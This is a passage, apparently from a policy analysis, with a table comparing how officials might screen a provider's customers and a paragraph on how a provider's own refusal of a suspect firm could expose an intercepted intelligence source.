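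| Match customers in government | Low, because the company learns only the answer about its own customer; the list could still leak from government | Moderate, because a "hold" can alert the customer, but officials can choose when to send it or let the order through |
| Rely on what providers can see | None, because the company has no secret to leak | Low, because any refusal rests on the provider's own findings |

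The intercept isn't safe even if the agency tells the provider nothing. The provider may still reject Firm X for its own reasons, perhaps because a reviewer dislikes the investor's accounts. The laboratory can't tell whether the refusal was based on its intercepted mail, so it may change how it communicates anyway. The agency would then lose the source without having stopped anything, and it couldn't have asked the provider to soften the refusal because it had told the provider nothing.
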